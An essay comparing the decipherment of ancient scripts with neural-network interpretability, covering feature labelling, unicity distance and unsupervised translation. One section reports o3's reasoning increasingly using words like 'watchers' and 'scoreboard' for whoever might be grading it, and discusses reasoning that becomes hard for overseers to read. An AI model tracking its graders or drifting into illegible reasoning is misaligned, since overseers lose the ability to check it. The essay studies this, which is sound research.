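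Tatiana Proskouriakoff used dates in the same way. In 1960, when she published her study of Piedras Negras, a ruined Maya city in Guatemala, scholars could read Maya numbers and dates but little else, and most thought the monuments recorded astronomy and the worship of time. She noticed that the city's carved stones stood in groups, each beginning with a picture of a figure seated in a raised niche. The text gave one date with a sign that looks like a head bandaged for toothache, and an earlier date with a sign that looks like an upturned frog. The frog date was 12 to 31 years before the toothache date, and no group covered more than a human lifetime.

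The dates stop and start again every few decades, which makes sense if the frog sign marks a birth and the toothache sign marks a ruler's accession. Planets wouldn't explain this pattern. By modern reckoning, three successive rulers took the throne in 639, 687 and 729, at the ages of 12, 22 and 27, each within about a year of his predecessor's death. They died at 60, 64 and 56. Later scholars who could read the signs by sound found that the frog sign does mean "was born". Proskouriakoff had reached that reading without knowing how any of the signs sounded, although her intervals couldn't have ruled out a naming ceremony a few days after the birth.

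### Words that occur once

Unlike ku-ro and the frog sign, most words occur only a few times. In a typical long text, about half of the different words appear only once. One of them in the Hebrew Bible is *gopher*, the wood from which Noah builds the ark. The context shows that it's a kind of wood, presumably a good one for boats, but many trees fit that description. Reading the rest of the Bible more carefully won't narrow the choice, because the word doesn't appear again. Some modern translations use "cypress", which is a guess, and the King James Version prints "gopher wood".

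A single occurrence can be enough to interpret a word when other evidence is strong. The Linear B word a-no-we appears beside a drawing of a pot with no handles, and both its sounds and the Greek language support the reading "without handles". But a word that occurs a hundred times in the same formula effectively has only one context.

### Meanings that never come apart

Even many different contexts may fail to separate two meanings. Suppose a word appears beside every sheep in a palace's records, and the palace taxed every sheep it recorded and no other animal. The word could mean "sheep" or "taxed animal". If we call these hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and the records $d$, Bayes' rule gives

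$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid d)}{P(H_2 \mid d)} = \frac{P(d \mid H_1)}{P(d \mid H_2)} \cdot \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

Both hypotheses predict the records equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and our confidence in each hypothesis stays the same. It would still stay the same if we found ten thousand more tablets of this kind, but a single tablet with an untaxed sheep would change it.

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that some meanings would stay together even if we had all possible evidence. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The argument goes roughly like this:

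1. The linguist's only evidence is behaviour: what speakers say, and what they agree to, in circumstances that she can observe too.
2. Speakers agree to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and not otherwise.
3. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are the undetached parts of a rabbit. Pointing at the rabbit is also pointing at its parts.
4. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she must first translate "is the same as", and if she takes "gavagai" to mean "rabbit part", she can translate that phrase as "belongs with" and make all the answers come out right.
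5. So at least two complete translations fit all possible evidence and disagree about what the word refers to.
6. There is nothing more to meaning than behaviour, so neither translation is the correct one.

Noam Chomsky objected to the last step because theories in physics also go beyond the evidence, and we don't conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true. Quine replied that translation is different, because two translators could agree on every physical fact and still disagree about the translation. His reply depends on his view that meaning is a matter of behaviour, which few philosophers now share.

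Gareth Evans attacked the fourth and fifth steps in 1975. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", speakers should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot, and presumably they don't. A defender of Quine can retranslate "white" as "part of something white". But every such repair makes the translation more complicated, and Evans thought that the simpler one better explained why people speak as they do. Methodical linguists seem to agree, and psychologists have found that young children tend to assume that a new word for an unfamiliar thing names the whole thing.

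People rarely misunderstand one another about rabbits because the speaker and the learner share this habit. A neural network may not have it, so an interpreter can't rely on its own sense of which meaning is natural. But Quine's first premise doesn't hold for networks, since researchers can look inside them as well as watch what they do. In practice, the problem in the taxed sheep example is probably bigger than the one in the rabbit parts example.

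### Naming features from examples

Researchers usually label a feature by asking a person or a language model what the passages that activate it most have in common. Steven Bills and colleagues (2023) automated this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron. A model then predicted from the label alone how active the neuron would be on each word, and each label was scored by how well the predictions tracked the real activity. Only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. Labels for features from sparse autoencoders usually score higher, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

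The label researchers give a neuron depends on which texts they use. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model, and found that the sentences that activated a neuron most could convincingly suggest one concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Similarly, a scholar who had only the palace's tax lists could give a sign a convincing meaning that other texts would not support.

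A high score also doesn't show that anyone has found a concept the model learned. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features of trained models. This can happen because each word enters even a random network as its own list of numbers, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to label.

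The worst case is a labeller that lacks the concept. Suppose a chess program has a feature for positions in which White can force a win. The labeller sees fifty of these positions, can't do the search, and notices that White has more pieces in 45 of them. It writes "White is ahead on material". Tested on new positions, the label is right most of the time, and the researchers treat the exceptions as noise. But those exceptions are the evidence that the feature represents something other than material. A nearly correct label can therefore hide a missing concept that a low score would have revealed.

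### Odd words in chains of thought

In one current case, the unfamiliar signs are English words. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which makes whatever a model wrote before a rewarded answer more likely in future. After this training, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025, had a peculiar vocabulary that included "marinade", "disclaim", "vantage", "overshadow" and "illusions".

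In March 2026, OpenAI published measurements of three less conspicuous words, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", in successive versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training. Early versions rarely used the words, but later versions used them more often, and more of the uses referred to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading the work rather than to something in the task. The researchers had to read a great deal of text to notice this, because the words look normal. The stranger words are easier to catch, because researchers can compare how often they appear in the model's reasoning and in web text. In some of o3's reasoning, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in web text.

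Observers can work out what some of the words mean from how they are used. o3 and its successors use "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety research or testing. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote that some programs in a dataset might be invalid because of "code illusions", which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took to mean solutions that might not really work. "Marinade" is harder to interpret. GPT-5 once wrote that it must "ensure marinade" just before naming a model that its program had to call, so the word might mean a requirement, but METR's evaluators saw many other uses and couldn't settle on a meaning.

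| Word | Typical use | Can observers gloss it? |
|---|---|---|
| watchers | people or programs that may check the work | yes, and it is close to ordinary English |
| Redwood | almost anything to do with AI safety testing | yes, loosely |
| illusions | mistakes or invalid solutions, as in "code illusions" | sometimes |
| vantage | "bigger vantage" before a broader consideration | sometimes |
| disclaim | to deny or declare, but also in long repeated strings | sometimes |
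| marinade | once before a requirement, often in a fixed phrase | no |

The number of examples can be deceptive here. One reader of o3's published reasoning counted 114 uses of "marinade" in a set of transcripts and found that 100 of them were in the same four-word phrase. Asking the models hasn't helped much either. GPT-5 explained "marinade" as a hard requirement on one occasion and gave unrelated answers on others, and o3 treated a string of its own favourite words as a code to crack. (A model may handle words in a user's message differently from words in its own reasoning, so this doesn't prove that the words were meaningless when it wrote them.)

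*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible explanations for the strange words, which differ on whether the words mean anything. One is that the model is developing a more efficient language. Another is that the words are accidental by-products: if a model happens to repeat a word during a successful attempt, training reinforces the repetition along with the good reasoning. A third is that the words help the model without meaning anything, perhaps by pushing earlier text further away so that the model can leave an unproductive line of reasoning. Deleting the words should hurt performance a lot if they are a language and hardly at all if they are by-products. 1a3orn also suggests checking whether the words' frequencies follow the pattern found in human languages, but this is a weak test because randomly typed letters produce a similar pattern.

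The deletion test supports the view that unreadable text carries meaning less strongly than it once seemed to. Arun Jose (2025) found unreadable passages in the reasoning of several models, including DeepSeek's R1, and reported that performance fell considerably without them. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) reran the R1 part of the study on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score dropped from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29% scored above 7. R1 also answered more questions correctly. Jose accepted that a faulty setup had probably contaminated the R1 results, but still found the evidence that models make some use of unreadable text interesting. R1 is therefore no longer good evidence that reasoning models generally become unreadable, though o3's vocabulary isn't in doubt.

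Both sides may be right about different parts of that vocabulary. "Watchers" and "Redwood" clearly carry meaning, since readers can predict how the models will use them. Strings that repeat "disclaim" and "illusions" dozens of times probably carry none. These strings were much rarer before o3's safety training, but the shifted words were already there, which suggests the two have different causes. Still, knowing the words doesn't make the reasoning easy to interpret. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one author said that o3's reasoning is often "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why it acted as it did.

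There is also a theoretical argument that vocabulary can drift without limit. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure the drift of a model $\pi$ by

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in response to a prompt $x$. The quantity is large when the model hardly ever writes what people would. They prove that training on imitation of fixed examples keeps it below some limit, while training that rewards only correct answers doesn't. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best achievable reward.

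These theorems are weaker than they sound. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that reasoned in flawless English and almost never gave a wrong answer would also have enormous drift by this measure. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the drift, but argue that the reasoning must then have changed its meaning. That follows if the model writes the same mistaken reasoning as people and then gives the right answer, but not if it picks the better of the arguments people already make. In their experiments, separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data developed different usage, so a glossary for one model may be useless for the next.

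### What an experimenter can separate

A researcher with access to a model can write texts that test competing hypotheses, as a tablet with an untaxed sheep would. If a feature activates on texts about Paris, it might represent the city, the capital of France or the letters in the name. In a story where France has moved its capital to Lyon, these hypotheses predict different activity. In terms of Bayes' rule, the researcher chooses an input for which $P(d \mid H_1)$ and $P(d \mid H_2)$ are far apart.

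Experiments can also distinguish a word's meaning from its effect. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that "Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in the training data of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model. Nobody could tell from the text alone whether "Okay" merely accompanies careful reasoning or helps start it. So they made the model begin its answers with a paragraph break and "Okay", and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%.

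They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller set of training data and retrained the model from an earlier point. When answers began with "Chicken", the retrained model got 37.2% of the problems right, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data, which tended to start writing about chicken nuggets. In other contexts, the retrained model still used "chicken" for the bird or the food. A lexicographer would need to see both the model's mathematics and its recipes to learn that the word affects reasoning and also refers to a bird. A cue's effect also depends on its position. In the released model, inserting "Okay" in the first or second paragraph of an answer gave about 70% accuracy, but inserting it later gave 23% to 30%, worse than leaving it out.

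A similar experiment could test the proposed meaning of "marinade". Researchers would stop the model after it wrote the word, replace it with "requirement", and let the model continue. If the proposed meaning is right, the model should do about as well as it does with "marinade" left in place, and better than when they delete the word or substitute an unrelated one. OpenAI could run this test on o3, but outsiders can't edit o3's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b doesn't seem to use the same vocabulary.

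Steering adds evidence that no collection of texts contains. If researchers strengthen a feature that activates on rabbits, the model might write about rabbits, write about Easter, or show no noticeable change. The first result would support the label "rabbit", and the others would suggest that the feature's role in producing text differs from what its contexts imply. But strong steering can push activations beyond their natural range, and the result may then be weak evidence of the feature's normal role.

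Researchers also have to think of the rival meanings before they can design a test to separate them. If they had labelled the chess feature "White is ahead on material", they could easily build positions in which White is behind on material but winning, provided they had thought that the feature might represent winning instead. If no chess player had the program's concept, researchers could still collect the positions where the label fails and look for what those have in common. They would then have better examples, but would still need to learn the concept from them.

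## Where decipherment failed, and what was lacking

Decipherers can test their guesses only against the inscriptions that survived, and for several scripts those haven't been enough, even after a century of work and some recent help from AI. The obstacles differ from script to script. Scholars can pronounce some of these scripts almost perfectly, but for another they can't agree whether the signs record a language at all.

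### Etruscan and Meroitic: sounds without meanings

Etruscan, which people spoke in central Italy before Latin replaced it, survives in about 13,000 inscriptions. Scholars can sound out the letters, but most of the inscriptions are short texts from tombs that give the dead person's name, family and age. From these they know that *clan* means "son", *puia* means "wife" and *avil* means "year". The longest text is a linen book that somebody cut into strips to wrap an Egyptian mummy. It has about 1,200 legible words and describes a calendar of rituals, so the vocabulary known from tombs explains little of it.

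Some finds give clues to the meanings of Etruscan number words. In 1964 archaeologists at Pyrgi, on the coast near Rome, found gold sheets with a dedication in both Etruscan and Phoenician. The Phoenician text mentions the third year of a reign and the Etruscan has *ci avil*, which suggests that *ci* means "three". A pair of dice with words instead of dots supplies the other small numbers, but scholars still dispute which of *huth* and *sa* is four and which is six. On the dice, *thu* ("one") is opposite *huth*, and *ci* is opposite *sa*. If opposite faces add up to seven, as on modern dice, *huth* must be six and *sa* four. But some Etruscan dice are arranged differently, and Hyttenia, an old Greek name for a group of four towns, suggests that *huth* was four.

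Meroitic, the language of the ancient kingdom of Kush in Sudan, is less well understood. Francis Llewellyn Griffith worked out the sounds of its 23 signs around 1911, using names that also appear in Egyptian texts. Some 2,000 inscriptions are known, but scholars are confident of the meanings of only about a hundred words. They can follow a typical epitaph, with its invocation of Isis and Osiris, the names of the dead person's parents and a request for plenty of water and bread. They still can't understand most of a long royal inscription that may describe a war with Rome. The linguist Claude Rilly has argued that Meroitic is related to Nubian and several other African languages. Comparison with them has helped with some words, but the relationship is distant.

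If Etruscan scholars could watch one person buy *huth* eggs, they would know which number *huth* means on the dice. An interpretability researcher can set up a comparable test for a puzzling feature in an afternoon, but it helps only if the researcher could recognise the feature's meaning.

### Linear A: no parallel text and no known relative

Only about 7,500 characters of Linear A survive, according to the technology magazine Stuff. The script shares about 60 syllable signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess at the sounds of many words, and the sums on the tablets suggest that *ku-ro* means something like "total". But scholars have no parallel text or known related language.

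In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, announced that Linear A records an extinct Semitic language, a forerunner of Hebrew. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), written by an acquaintance of Di Mino, dates the breakthrough to 22 May, when he was studying a formula that recurs in prayers. He guessed that one word in it came from a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He had used AI to write programs that organised the texts, but compared them with Semitic inscriptions himself. He arrived at values for 40 signs and a lexicon of 408 words. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work that June, and *Stuff* still treats Linear A as undeciphered.

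A long lexicon is less impressive than it sounds, because Semitic roots are easy to find by accident. Most of them consist of three consonants. A script like Linear B distinguishes only about a dozen consonants, which allows $12^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations of three. Biblical Hebrew has roughly 1,500 roots. If we scattered them at random over those combinations, the share with at least one root would be

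$$1 - e^{-1500/1728} \approx 58\%.$$

So more than half of all meaningless three-syllable words would have a Hebrew "root". Adding Akkadian and Arabic would raise the figure. The calculation is rough, since real roots aren't random and the script can't write some Hebrew consonants. But it means the number of matches isn't good evidence unless a wrong language produces far fewer.

Computers can help rule out possible relatives of a language. Freethink's *Bringing lost languages back to life with AI* describes an MIT algorithm that correctly picked the closest relatives of Ugaritic and Gothic. When the researchers gave it Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain, it found that Basque was the closest of several candidates, but not close enough to be related. This result doesn't reveal what the Iberian texts mean.

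A living related language does not guarantee success either. Nobody has come close to a convincing reading of Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, although the islanders still speak a related language and the corpus has perhaps 12,000 characters, some of them in long texts. The computational linguist Richard Sproat told Long Now that those conditions make the script "kind of a decipherer's dream".

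Interpreting a language model trained on human writing is more like deciphering Ugaritic than Linear A, because the interpreter knows the languages the model learned from. A model trained only on DNA sequences is harder to interpret. Biologists know what some stretches of DNA do and can use those as anchors, but no human language describes the rest of what the model has learned.

### How much text makes a solution unique

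In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave "too little text" a precise meaning. He worked out how long a coded message has to be before only one solution makes sense, and called this length the unicity distance.

Take a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another letter throughout a message. The key is the table of replacements. There are $26!$ possible tables, so the information needed to pick one, called the entropy of the key, is

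$$H(K) = \log_2 26! \approx 88.4 \text{ bits}.$$

A letter could carry $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits if all letters were equally likely and independent. English letters carry only about 1.5 bits each, because a reader can often guess the next one. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy $D$, and it is what gives wrong keys away. With every extra letter, only about one wrong key in $2^{3.2} \approx 9$ continues to give plausible English. After $N$ letters, the number of wrong keys that still work is about $2^{88.4 - 3.2N}$, and it drops below one when $N$ passes

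$$U = \frac{H(K)}{D} = \frac{88.4}{3.2} \approx 28 \text{ letters}.$$

Shannon found that this agreed with experience. Messages in this type of code usually have several solutions at 20 letters and nearly always just one at 30. He also warned that a solution to a text no longer than the unicity distance is highly suspicious.

All of this assumes that the codebreaker knows the message is in English. Suppose instead that it could be in any of 7,000 languages, all about as redundant as English, and that she has good statistics for each. Identifying the language adds $\log_2 7000 \approx 12.8$ bits to the key, so she needs just four more letters. Not knowing *which* known language a text is written in is therefore a small problem.

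The serious problem is a language that isn't on the list. Minoan was presumably as redundant as any other language, but a decipherer can use that redundancy only if she can tell good Minoan from bad. If she can't, $D$ is close to zero for her, and $U$ grows without limit. She still knows some things about languages in general, such as that they tend to alternate consonants and vowels. If that sort of knowledge were worth 0.4 bits per letter, she'd need 221 letters instead of 28. Even then she would recover only the sounds, which would put her in the same position as Etruscan scholars today.

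### The Phaistos Disk and readings made to fit

The Phaistos Disk has 241 stamped impressions of 45 different signs. Suppose we knew which 45 syllables the signs stand for, but not which sign stands for which syllable. Matching them up would take $\log_2 45! \approx 186$ bits, so a usable redundancy of 0.8 bits per impression would be enough for a unique solution. We might get that much in a well-known language. The Disk is therefore too short mainly because we don't know its language. Times Higher Education's *Silent letters from the past* sees no hope of a decipherment for the same reason, unless excavators find more of the script.

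*3,800-Year-Old Phaistos Disk's Script May Have Been Designed to Conceal Sacred Texts* (Altuntaş, 2026) describes a new experiment on the Disk, published by Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne. Davis first gave 15 signs the sounds of the Linear A signs they look like. He then chose sounds for the other 30 by looking at how signs combine in 904 Linear A words. With these values, 108 of the 115 different pairs of neighbouring signs on the Disk (94%) also occur in Linear A.

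Davis says he designed the experiment to make this figure as high as possible and that it isn't a decipherment. With 30 values to adjust, one would expect a high score. A more informative test would be to disguise a Greek text of the same length, run the same procedure on it, and see whether it also reached about 94%. Davis's earlier comparison, from 2018, is better evidence because he didn't choose any sounds to improve the match. He compared how signs occur together and found that the Disk resembled Linear A but not Linear B. That supports a shared language, though 241 impressions is a small sample.

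Interpretability researchers rarely run short of data. Suppose they have to match 16,000 features to 16,000 concepts, one to one. Specifying the right matching takes about 200,000 bits. If each activation supplied a hundredth of a bit, 20 million activations would be enough, and researchers often collect more than that. But no number of activations is enough if $D$ is zero, and it is zero for a concept that the interpreter can't distinguish from the other candidates. AI researchers can therefore avoid the Disk's shortage of text, but they may not be able to avoid a gap in the interpreter's knowledge like the decipherer's ignorance of Minoan.

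### Whether the Indus signs record a language

The cities of the Indus civilisation, in what is now Pakistan and north-west India, left about 4,000 inscriptions, mostly on small stone seals. The inscriptions average around five signs, and the longest on a single surface has 17. Scholars disagree on how many different signs there are. Many count about 400, but one recent list has nearly 700.

In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the Indus signs aren't writing. They pointed out that no literate civilisation is known to have left only texts as short as the Indus inscriptions, that many signs occur just once, and that signs repeat within an inscription less often than one would expect if they spelled out sounds. They thought the signs were emblems of gods, families or offices. The Indologist Asko Parpola replied that the earliest Egyptian inscriptions often have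 only two or three signs, yet they spell names. That seems a good answer to the argument about length, but it doesn't explain why longer texts didn't follow in the Indus cities over several centuries, as they did in Egypt.

Rajesh Rao and colleagues tried to settle the matter with statistics in 2009. They measured how hard it is to predict a sign $y$ from the sign $x$ before it, using the conditional entropy

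$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \log_2 P(y \mid x).$$

Conditional entropy is zero if each sign determines the next and high if signs follow one another at random. The Indus signs fell in between, close to Sumerian, Old Tamil and English and further from DNA and a programming language. Many things other than writing are also neither rigid nor random, which weakens the argument. In 2014 Sproat tested symbol systems that aren't writing, including totem poles and weather forecast icons, and found that the published entropy measures couldn't separate them from writing. A measure based on repetition could, and it grouped the Indus signs with the totem poles. Rao and colleagues replied that they had offered entropy as one piece of evidence among several, not as proof. The Indus inscriptions are so short that signs have little chance to repeat, so Sproat's measure doesn't settle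 the question either.

Some scholars take a middle position. Bahata Ansumali Mukhopadhyay argues in a Chennai library bulletin (RMRL, 2025) that the signs stood for whole words or ideas, and that the central part of an inscription named a taxed commodity or a licensed craft. On this view, the seals could convey information without spelling out sentences.

Despite this, people have proposed readings of the Indus inscriptions, including two recent ones that can't both be right. In *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script*, yajnadevam (2024) treats the inscriptions as a large cryptogram of the type Shannon described and reads them as grammatical Sanskrit. On 24 November 2026, Siva Raj, a data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator had used Anthropic's model Claude to read almost two-thirds of them as Old Tamil.

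Raj's method is the more interesting because it included a control. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that Claude first refused because there was no Rosetta Stone, and Raj then told it to imitate the decipherment of Linear B. He assumed that most signs are pictures that stand for words and that seals contain names and titles. Claude interpreted each sign as a picture of something, such as a fish, and translated it into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. Tamil gave the best proper names. The control scrambled the signs on each seal, and a sound method should have found little to read in the result.

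But scrambling tests only whether the order of the signs matters. Order would matter in almost any system where seals have a standard opening and ending, so passing the test doesn't favour Tamil over other languages. Harsha Garlapati ran a better control by putting Japanese through the same code. It produced a Japanese reading of the same seal, though nobody thinks the Indus people spoke Japanese. Someone who can read a picture as any of several words and choose the one that makes a name has a very large key and hardly any redundancy to check it with.

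Researchers who study AI models should expect this failure to recur. The high-scoring labels for features of random networks were one example. Controls are easier to run on models than on ancient scripts. A researcher can run a method on a random network, or give a verbalizer activations from an unrelated text, and see whether the resulting explanation is just as convincing. An equivalent control for the Indus seals would require 4,000 seals from an otherwise identical civilisation that certainly had no writing, which nobody can obtain.

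### What theory promises without parallel texts

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, enough text can make up for having no parallel text and no related language. The method, designed with sperm whales in mind, starts without any information about the whales' language, but it has a model of which English texts are plausible, called a prior. From a set of possible translators, it picks the one whose output is most plausible overall.

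One of their two models is a network of facts about who eats whom. Suppose we know in English that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and sharks eat sharks, and we have the Welsh sentences "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog". *Siarc* is the only word that occurs twice in one sentence, so it should mean "shark", and the rest soon follows. Let $n$ be the number of English words, $r$ the number of foreign ones, $d$ the average number of facts per English word, $m$ the number of foreign sentences, and $\alpha$ the agreement between the two networks, from 0 to 1. With high probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant multiple of $A + B$, where

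$$A = \frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^2} \quad\text{and}\quad B = \sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m\,\alpha^2}}.$$

The term $B$ shrinks as the number of sentences $m$ grows, but $A$ doesn't depend on $m$, so when the languages have few facts in common, even unlimited text may leave errors. If the agreement halves, the translator needs four times as many facts per word. Surprisingly, a richer language is easier to translate.

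Their other model assumes no structure in the foreign language, only that some things are nonsense to both sides. "I died 3 times tomorrow" is a sentence that neither whales nor people should need. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of all texts is nonsense of this kind, and a bad translator gets a share $\varepsilon$ of texts wrong. Each error has a chance $\alpha$ of producing nonsense, so the translator gets through $m$ texts undetected with a probability of about $e^{-\alpha\varepsilon m}$. If there are $|\Theta|$ possible translators, we can expect to catch all the bad ones once

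$$\varepsilon > \frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha m}.$$

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a bound of this form and show that in general one can't do much better. It closely resembles Shannon's formula, dividing the size of the key by how well each text exposes mistakes. For the 186-bit key of the Phaistos Disk, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10% errors allowed, the bound is about 12,900 separate texts, even ignoring the constant factor, but there is only one Disk.

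The method depends on assumptions that missing concepts may violate. The right translator must be among the candidates and must give different messages different translations. The prior must also give every correct translation a nonzero probability. If whales routinely mention something that the English model scores as nonsense, the method rejects the correct translation along with the wrong ones. The paper defines a correct translation as whatever a mermaid fluent in both languages would write, and suggests that for a conversation about the whales' sonar she might write "(something about echolocation)". That would count as a success even though an English reader would learn almost nothing from it. The results also ignore the computation needed to find the best translator, and the experiments used small artificial languages, such as one with nine words.

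Goldwasser and colleagues also worry that two beings could converse through a wrong translator and both find the conversation natural. In 2025 three of the four, Orr Paradise, David Gruber and Adam Kalai, proposed a check for this. They translate a conversation one turn at a time and test whether the translations make more sense in their real order than when shuffled. An invented translation should have trouble passing, because the translator never sees the neighbouring turns. In 2023 the biologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi had proposed a stricter test, in which a machine must use an animal's own signals in several kinds of situation and get the response that another animal would get.

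Both tests have a counterpart for AI models. Researchers can give a verbalizer the activations from each paragraph separately and shuffle its descriptions. They can also steer the model with a feature and check whether its response matches the feature's label. The shuffling test is weaker here, because activations from a later paragraph contain some information from earlier ones.

### What changes when the target is an AI model

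Besides running the target model on new texts, an interpretability researcher can train an interpreter on the target's training data. These data are public for open models such as Olmo, and a second model trained on them would learn the same facts and many of the same habits. Scholars of Linear A have no comparable way to acquire the language and knowledge of the people who wrote it.

Interpretability researchers can also test their methods where they know the answer, which decipherers can do only with other scripts. For example, *Long Now* describes a neural network that grouped the signs of Cypro-Minoan, an undeciphered script from Cyprus with about 200 inscriptions, to work out which were variants of one another. The epigrapher Miguel Valério and his colleagues checked it on a related script that scholars can read, and it was right 70% of the time. Nobody knows whether it does as well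 on Cypro-Minoan. Interpretability researchers can come much closer to the real case by training a fact or a habit into a copy of the model they want to read, as with Gravos Brixuna. They still have to assume that a concept the model developed on its own would look like one they trained into it.

In other ways the decipherer is better off, because the people who wrote the texts had human bodies and human lives. Proskouriakoff recognised reigns because no series of dates exceeded a lifetime. Grotefend relied on the relationship between kings and their fathers. Scholars of Meroitic could guess that the dead would want bread and water. A language model has no human body or life. Its activations may represent something from human life that it read about, but they may also serve its own internal processing. Many language models, for instance, direct a large part of their attention to the first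 word-piece of a text, whatever it is, apparently because the attention has to go somewhere. Researchers worked that out by experiment, and knowing what people care about wouldn't have helped them.

Researchers can collect unlimited activations, but only from texts that somebody thinks to supply. A feature that is active only when the model has found a flaw in its own instructions may not appear in millions of ordinary documents. The researcher then has as little data on that feature as the Disk gives its decipherers, and she may not know that the feature exists.

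So interpretability should mostly avoid the failures that come from scarce text, and for language models it also has a known related language, which Linear A lacks. It will probably repeat the Indus failure whenever an interpreter can find meaning in anything and nobody tests it on the equivalent of Japanese. The hardest failure to avoid is the one in the theory of whale translation, where the interpreter treats the right answer as implausible or can't express it. More data would then make the interpreter more confident in whichever wrong answer fits best.

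## Whether the interpreter reports the target's knowledge or its own

An interpreter who can't find or express the right answer will often substitute one based on their own beliefs. This happened in two readings of ancient texts, one a blunder and the other fine scholarship.

### Kircher's hieroglyphs and Babylonian algebra

The Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher published translations of the hieroglyphs on Rome's obelisks between 1650 and 1666. He believed that Egyptian priests had used the signs as symbols of an ancient religious wisdom, which he thought he knew from late Greek philosophy. On one obelisk, a cartouche contains only the name of the pharaoh Apries. Kircher translated it as a sentence about using sacred ceremonies to obtain the benefits of Osiris and the Nile. He correctly argued that Coptic came from ancient Egyptian, a connection Champollion later relied on. But Kircher didn't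 think the obelisks spelled out Egyptian words, so his knowledge of Coptic couldn't help him correct his translations.

The other case is Babylonian mathematics. In the 1930s Otto Neugebauer and François Thureau-Dangin worked out that many problems on clay tablets from around 1800 BC are, in modern terms, quadratic equations. One tablet begins with a square whose area and side add up to 3/4:

$$x^2 + x = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

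The scribe takes 1, halves it, multiplies the half by itself, adds the resulting 1/4 to the 3/4, takes the square root of the total and subtracts 1/2. A modern student would do the same:

$$x = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For about fifty years, most historians therefore described the tablets as algebra. In the 1980s the Danish historian Jens Høyrup examined the scribes' choice of words. They had two words for adding, which they didn't use interchangeably. One, which Høyrup translates as "accumulate", sums the measures of two things, even an area and a length. The other, "append", joins one piece to another. In this problem the scribe accumulates the area and the side, but appends the 1/4 to the 3/4. The tablets also have two ways of subtracting and four of multiplying.

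Høyrup concluded that the scribes were cutting and moving shapes. They attached a strip of length $x$ and width 1 to the square, for a total area of 3/4. They cut the strip in half lengthwise and moved one half to an adjacent side of the square, making an L-shape whose missing corner is a square with sides of 1/2. Appending that corner completed a square with an area of 1 and a side of 1, and removing the extra width of 1/2 left $x$.

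The algebraic reading gets every number right, so checking the sums would never have exposed the problem. The translators had one concept of addition and used it for both words, so they missed a distinction that the scribes made. This was hard to notice because everything else fit well.

### What the standard test measures

A verbalizer may know a lot about the subject before it sees any activations, since it was usually trained on much of the same text as the target. When the target reads a sentence about New Zealand and the verbalizer reports that the country uses the dollar, the report is privileged information only if the target represented that fact. The verbalizer might instead have found only "New Zealand" in the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

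Li and colleagues tested two kinds of verbalizer. Patchscopes (Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) needs no training. Researchers copy one of the target's activations into a second model, which then completes a sentence such as "The official currency of". They repeat this at each of the second model's layers and count the result as correct if any attempt contains the right answer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on LatentQA, Alexander Pan and colleagues' 2024 dataset of questions and answers about activations. The trained verbalizer receives the activations for the whole input and answers once.

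The standard test asks about six relations, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. Li and colleagues added a simple baseline: they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the same question, without any activations. These are the average accuracies for two models with about 8 billion parameters each:

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
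| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

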